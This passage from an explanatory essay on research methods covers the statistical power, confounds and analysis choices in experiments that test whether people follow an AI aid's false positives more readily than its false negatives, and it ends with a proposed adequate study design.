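Experiment 2 therefore had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a ten-point gap. Detecting a gap half that size would require four times as many participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, f.

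The effects that Vicente and Matute observed were smaller than their experiments could reliably detect. They measured effect size with partial eta squared (η²), the share of variation that the type of error explains once variation due to other factors is removed. It was .006 in Experiment 2 and .015 in Experiment 3. Since f² = η² / (1 − η²), reliably detecting effects of those sizes would take about 1,300 and 515 participants, respectively.

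Neither number is a good basis for choosing the next study's sample size, because an observed effect is an unreliable estimate of the true one. *Interaction analyses* (2019) simulated 10,000 studies at each sample size and found that when the true effect is small, the small studies that reach significance overestimate it. It recommends choosing a sample large enough to detect plausible and meaningful effects, regardless of what the last study found.

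The same exaggeration may affect the early alarm experiments. The 2007 gauge experiment had eight students per group, and with groups that small, the difference between two groups has to be about one standard deviation to be significant. If the true difference was half that, any significant result would have been at least double the true difference.

### Does a warning help more against one kind of error?

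Vicente and Matute also tested for an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. They asked whether a warning would reduce acceptance of false positives more than acceptance of false negatives. In Experiment 2, the warning lowered acceptance by 20 points for false positives and 5 points for false negatives. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +34.

The warning made a significant difference only for participants who saw false positives, but this does not show that warnings work only against false positives. One effect can be just significant and the other just short of it even though the two hardly differ. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, inferring a difference from such a pattern lets studies that are too small to detect an interaction appear to find one. The correct test compares the two reductions directly, and in Experiment 2 it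 was not significant (p = .111).

An interaction of this kind combines four averages, each with its own chance variation. Its standard error in Experiment 2 was 9.7 points, twice the 4.8 points for the average gap between the two errors. Doubling the standard error quadruples the sample needed for an effect of the same size. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the required sample quadruples again, to 16 times the original, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

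Gelman had posed the problem as an exam question in a 2018 post of the same title. Suppose 1,000 studies each have 80% power to detect a main effect, and the interaction is half as large as the main effect. By the reasoning above, each study has about 11% power to detect the interaction, so around 110 would report a significant one. Nearly all of those estimates would have the right direction, but they would be at least 2.8 times the true size.

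*Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019) shows that the factor of 16 depends on how researchers define the two effects. Under one common definition, an interaction and a main effect of equal size are equally easy to detect. In practice, the number of participants needed depends on the pattern a researcher expects. The table shows how many are needed for 80% power if unwarned people have a ten-point gap, using the standard deviation from Experiment 2.

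| Gap with a warning | To detect the average gap | To detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (halved) | 650 | 5,800 |
| 0 points (removed) | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| −5 points (reversed) | 5,800 | 650 |

An interaction is hard to detect when a warning only shrinks the gap, and much easier to detect when the warning reverses it. According to Data Colada, some studies of reversals may need only 30% to 50% more people per group than a study of the original effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes 12 types of interaction because some are easier to detect than others, and describes interactions as often modest in size.

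The averages in Experiment 2 suggest a slight reversal, from +11 to −4. A study designed to detect such a reversal would need only about 600 participants. But a warning that makes people more careful seems more likely to shrink a gap than to reverse it, and 600 participants would be far too few to detect that smaller change. In an example from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, halving the interaction raises the required sample from 664 to 2,656, and halving it again raises the sample to 10,624.

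### More samples or more people?

Giving each participant more wrong labels would barely increase statistical power, because most of the variation in scores came from stable differences between people. If everyone had the same 35% chance of accepting a wrong "positive", chance alone would give their scores on ten samples a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual standard deviation was 40.

The squares of standard deviations add up, so removing all the variation from having only ten samples would leave

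√(0.40² − 0.15²) = 0.37

Even unlimited samples per participant would therefore reduce the number of participants needed by only about 14%. Ten samples already show fairly well whether a given person tends to accept the AI's errors, but they can't show how common such people are.

For the same reason, a researcher can't treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence. The 98 unwarned participants gave 980 answers to wrongly labelled samples. Analysing those answers as if they came from 980 people would give an interval from 5 to 17 points for the gap, which would count as a significant difference. The correct interval is wider, from −4 to 26 points, and includes zero, so the difference is not significant.

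The number of images matters too. The chest X-ray experiment contained only four missed cancers, so adding radiologists would make the results for those four more precise but reveal little about other cancers.

A more effective way to save participants is to show each person both kinds of error. Someone who defers to the AI will probably accept many wrong labels of either kind, and comparing her with herself removes that general tendency from the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between how often people accept one error and how often they accept the other, the number needed, relative to separate groups, is

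(1 − ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.5, a study would need a quarter as many people to detect a five-point gap, about 360 instead of 1,450. With no correlation, it would need half as many, because each person still supplies two measurements. The correlation could be negative if some people lean toward "positive" and others toward "negative", because people will accept wrong advice more often when it gives the answer they lean toward and less often when it gives the other.

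The drawback is carry-over, in which experience with one aid changes how people use the next. In Experiment 3, after the AI was switched off, unwarned participants who had worked with it still misclassified 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never had it. A participant who moved from an aid that made false positives to one that made false negatives would bring the habits she had learned from the first.

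A loss of trust can also persist. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University, people classified images with simulated AI advice whose accuracy fell in stages from about 90% to 45% and then returned to 90%. Their performance recovered when the advice improved, but their reported trust did not return to its earlier level.

Researchers often have half of the participants use the aids in one order and half in the other. This cancels carry-over from the first aid to the second only if the effect is equally strong in both directions. Suppose people are equally willing to accept misses and false alarms, but using a false-alarm-prone aid first lowers their acceptance of misses by 10 points, while using a miss-prone aid first lowers their acceptance of false alarms by only 2 points. Averaged over the two orders, acceptance falls by 5 points for misses and 1 point for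 false alarms. The study would report a 4-point gap caused entirely by carry-over.

If a single aid makes both kinds of error, participants don't have to switch between aids. Researchers can then test which kind of wrong advice people are more likely to follow, but not which kind of error does more to change how they treat later advice, because every participant has experienced both. Testing the second question requires separate groups and therefore many more people.

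### Do the experiments show a difference when combined?

Participants in both Experiment 2 and Experiment 3 made somewhat more errors when the AI's mistakes were false positives. Neither difference was significant, but two weak results in the same direction can be stronger together. Stouffer's method combines them by converting each p-value to a z-score, adding the scores and dividing by the square root of the number of studies. The p-values of .269 and .060 become 1.11 and 1.88:

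z = (1.11 + 1.88) / √2 = 2.11

That corresponds to a p-value of .035, below the usual threshold of .05. It would still be wrong to call it a discovery.

One problem is that the p-value from Experiment 3 is based partly on data from the 78 people who had no AI and so never saw a wrong label. This problem also affects the combined p-value.

Colour could also explain the difference, because in both experiments the participants who saw false positives were the ones looking for light cells. If light cells are a harder sign to use, combining the experiments would make the evidence look stronger without showing whether colour or the type of error was the cause. Experiment 1 had the opposite arrangement, which counts against colour as the whole explanation, but the hypothesis came from its surprising result. Adding its p-value of .003 would bring the combined p-value to about .0006, but would use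 that result both to form the hypothesis and to test it.

The decision to combine the results also came after they were known. Fisher's method, another standard way of combining p-values, gives about .08 for the same two experiments, partly because it ignores whether the differences point the same way. A version that accounts for direction gives about .05. Someone choosing among these methods afterwards could report either a significant or a nonsignificant result. A combined p-value of .035 is a good reason to run a larger experiment with the method fixed in advance.

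### What else can create or hide a difference?

A large sample makes the estimate of a difference more precise, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. The experiments described so far suggest six explanations, other than the type of error, that a study has to rule out.

| Possible cause | How it can mislead | A way to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | A false-alarm-prone alarm sounds more often, and each sound may interrupt other work even when it is true | Label every case, or give all groups equally many alerts |
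| Base rate | When the condition is rare, a "yes" is wrong more often than a "no" from an equally accurate aid, so people have more reason to doubt it | Use equal numbers of cases with and without the condition |
| Difficulty of the cases | Healthy tissue that fools an AI often looks suspicious to people too, so they would make the same mistake unaided | Show the same case to different people with a right label, a wrong label and none |
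| Salience | People seldom discover what a silent alarm has missed | Make both labels equally prominent and give feedback on every case |
| Unequal costs | Someone who fears missing a disease may accept a "positive" that she thinks is probably wrong | Set a payment for each error, or ask people how they weigh them |
| Error rates near zero | If almost nobody accepts either error, a real difference has no room to appear | Test the task beforehand and make it harder |

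These causes can also cancel out. Suppose fear of missing a disease raises people's acceptance of false positives by 8 percentage points, but the healthy images are easier to judge, which lowers acceptance by 8 points. Even a large study would then find no gap, and researchers might conclude that the type of error doesn't matter, although both causes affected people's decisions.

Even when error rates near zero leave some room for a difference, the result can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. If wrong labels raise errors from 2% to 12% on one kind of case and from 20% to 30% on the other, both increases are ten points, but the odds of an error rise almost sevenfold in the first and less than twofold in the second. A researcher who hasn't chosen a scale beforehand could report equal effects or a large asymmetry from the same answers. In the earlier experiments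 that Vicente and Matute cite, people working alone made errors on only 0% to 6% of the samples, which is low enough for the choice of scale to matter.

### How can a study show that there is no difference?

An equivalence test can provide evidence that two effects are nearly equal, which a non-significant result alone does not. The researcher first chooses the smallest gap that would matter in practice, say ten points. She then tests two claims, that the true gap is at least ten points in one direction and that it is at least ten points in the other. If the data reject both, she can conclude that any gap is smaller than ten points. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

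For the average gap in Experiment 2, the 90% interval runs from −4.5 to +11.5 points, so the test narrowly fails. It would pass with a limit of 12 points, but that limit would be hard to defend. The warning itself reduced acceptance of wrong labels by 12.5 points on average, which Vicente and Matute considered worth recommending to policymakers.

Ruling out a gap takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. If the true gap were zero, a study with separate groups would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under ten points, and about 1,590 to show that it is under five.

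A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if there is no gap with how probable they are if there is one. A factor of 5 in favour of no gap means that the data are five times as probable if there is no gap as if there is one. Researchers often treat a factor of 3 as the threshold for moderate evidence.

To calculate the factor, researchers have to specify how large a gap they would expect if one existed. For the average gap of 3.5 points in Experiment 2, that choice determines the result. The factors in the table are based on the assumption that a gap could go either way, with its possible sizes following a normal curve centred on zero.

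| Standard deviation of the expected gap | Bayes factor in favour of no gap |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.3 |
| 10 points | 1.9 |
| 30 points | 4.9 |

The data are some evidence against the very large gaps that a standard deviation of 30 allows, but they hardly distinguish no gap from a gap of five or ten points. A paper that reported only the factor of 4.9 would seem to have shown that the type of error doesn't matter.

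*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) used Bayes factors to support a finding of no effect. Its 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human advisor, who in some conditions failed to notice an invalid choice. The advisor worked alone, asked an AI to check the choice, or had an AI that checked automatically. The advisor made the errors, not the AI, so the study can't compare false positives with false negatives, but it shows how to interpret evidence that an effect is absent.

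Errors lowered trust in the advisor, and which of the two forms of AI oversight was used made no significant difference. Bayes factors of 3.6 to 14.5 favoured the conclusion that the form of oversight did not change how much errors lowered trust. Kim and colleagues caution that smaller interactions remain possible, because this part of the study had only 73% power to detect an f of 0.25. The Bayes factors are consistent with that caution because they compare "no effect" with effects of the size that the software's default settings assume, and a much smaller effect could exist without changing them greatly.

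The Bayes factors also leave out the participants whose advisor worked alone, and the largest contrast involved that group. Willingness to use the advisor again, on a seven-point scale, was 1.97 points lower after an error when the advisor worked alone and 0.61 points lower when an AI check was automatic. Based on the published averages, the 95% interval for the difference between those drops is about 0.2 to 2.6 points. Picking out the largest contrast after seeing the results exaggerates its importance, and the planned interaction test was not significant. Still, the study's evidence against an effect covers only the choice between two forms of AI checking, so it does not show that having an AI check makes no difference.

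The Paderborn study's method would be better for comparing the effects of false positives and false negatives. Its 131 participants classified 216 images alone in one session and 216 with simulated AI advice in another, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without advice. They tested whether telling people to stay sceptical of the AI would help.

The analysis estimates d′ and c for each participant and assumes that these values come from a wider distribution for the group. A realistic AI is usually right, so each participant sees few wrong labels, and their d′ on those cases is uncertain. The model includes that uncertainty in the group's result, whereas the usual method treats a d′ from 20 trials as if it were as precise as one from 200.

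| Change in d′ from the unaided session (95% interval) | Neutral instructions | Told to stay sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was correct | +1.5 (1.5 to 1.6) | +1.4 (1.3 to 1.5) |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 (−0.79 to −0.57) | −0.64 (−0.76 to −0.52) |

The sceptical instruction reduced the benefit of correct advice by 0.13, with an interval that excluded zero. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. A simpler analysis of how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer gave Bayes factors of about 14 and 33 in favour of no difference between the groups. However, that analysis appears to treat thousands of answers from 131 people as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. It also measured agreement, so its results are compatible with a small change in how well people told the images apart.

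*Interacting with fallible AI* separates correct advice from wrong advice, but it doesn't separate "yes" advice from "no" advice. To compare false positives with false negatives, researchers could fit the same kind of model to each person's criterion in three conditions, which are unaided, after a "yes" and after a "no". They could then estimate Meyer's compliance and reliance for each person, including the uncertainty from having a limited number of trials.

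### What would an adequate study look like?

To find out whether people follow false positives or false negatives more, researchers could give every participant a single aid that makes both errors. Suppose 50 images show the condition and 50 don't, and the aid mislabels 10 of each. Its "yes" and its "no" would then both be right 80% of the time. Each image should appear with a right label for some participants, a wrong label for others and no label for a control group, so that unusually difficult images don't bias the comparison. If one of two colours marks the disease, each colour should mark it for half of the participants, and both halves should see both kinds of error.

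The images should be hard enough that unaided people misjudge about 20% of them. A typical participant's own judgment would then be about as reliable as the AI's label. When the two disagreed, each would be about equally likely to be right, so a slight preference for one answer would show up clearly in the participant's decisions.

A control group or an earlier unaided session lets researchers separate the AI's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway, a problem that von Felten and colleagues also raise. Asking participants for each answer just before showing them the AI's label would be less suitable, because the AI would then confirm or contradict a decision they had already made, as it did in the rotated-object puzzle.

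Before collecting data, the researchers should publicly register the smallest gap they care about, their measure and their planned analysis. If that gap is five points and people vary as much as they did in Experiment 2, about 800 participants using the AI would be enough to detect it or rule it out, even if people's acceptance of one error is uncorrelated with their acceptance of the other. Vicente and Matute paid about £1.30 per person for a session of 13 or 14 minutes, so paying 800 people at that rate would cost around £1,000.

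Those participants should lose the same amount for either mistake. Adding another 800 who lose more for a miss would show whether the stakes explain a preference for false positives. Testing this requires more data because it is an interaction. With 1,600 people, the researchers could reliably detect a change of about seven points in the gap.

Testing whether one type of error changes people's later behaviour more than the other would require giving different groups different aids. One group's aid could make only false alarms, another's only misses, and a third's no errors. All three groups would then receive the same series of correct advice, and researchers would compare how readily they followed each "yes" and each "no". With about 800 people per group, the researchers could rule out a five-point difference between any two aids if responses varied as much as in Experiment 2.

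No one could recruit 800 radiologists for such a study. If radiologists varied as much as online participants and the correlation between the two errors was 0.5, a study of ten radiologists, each seeing both kinds of error, would have an interval of about 24 points on either side of its estimate. Using fifty radiologists at several hospitals, all reading the same images under the same rules, would narrow the interval to about ten points on either side.
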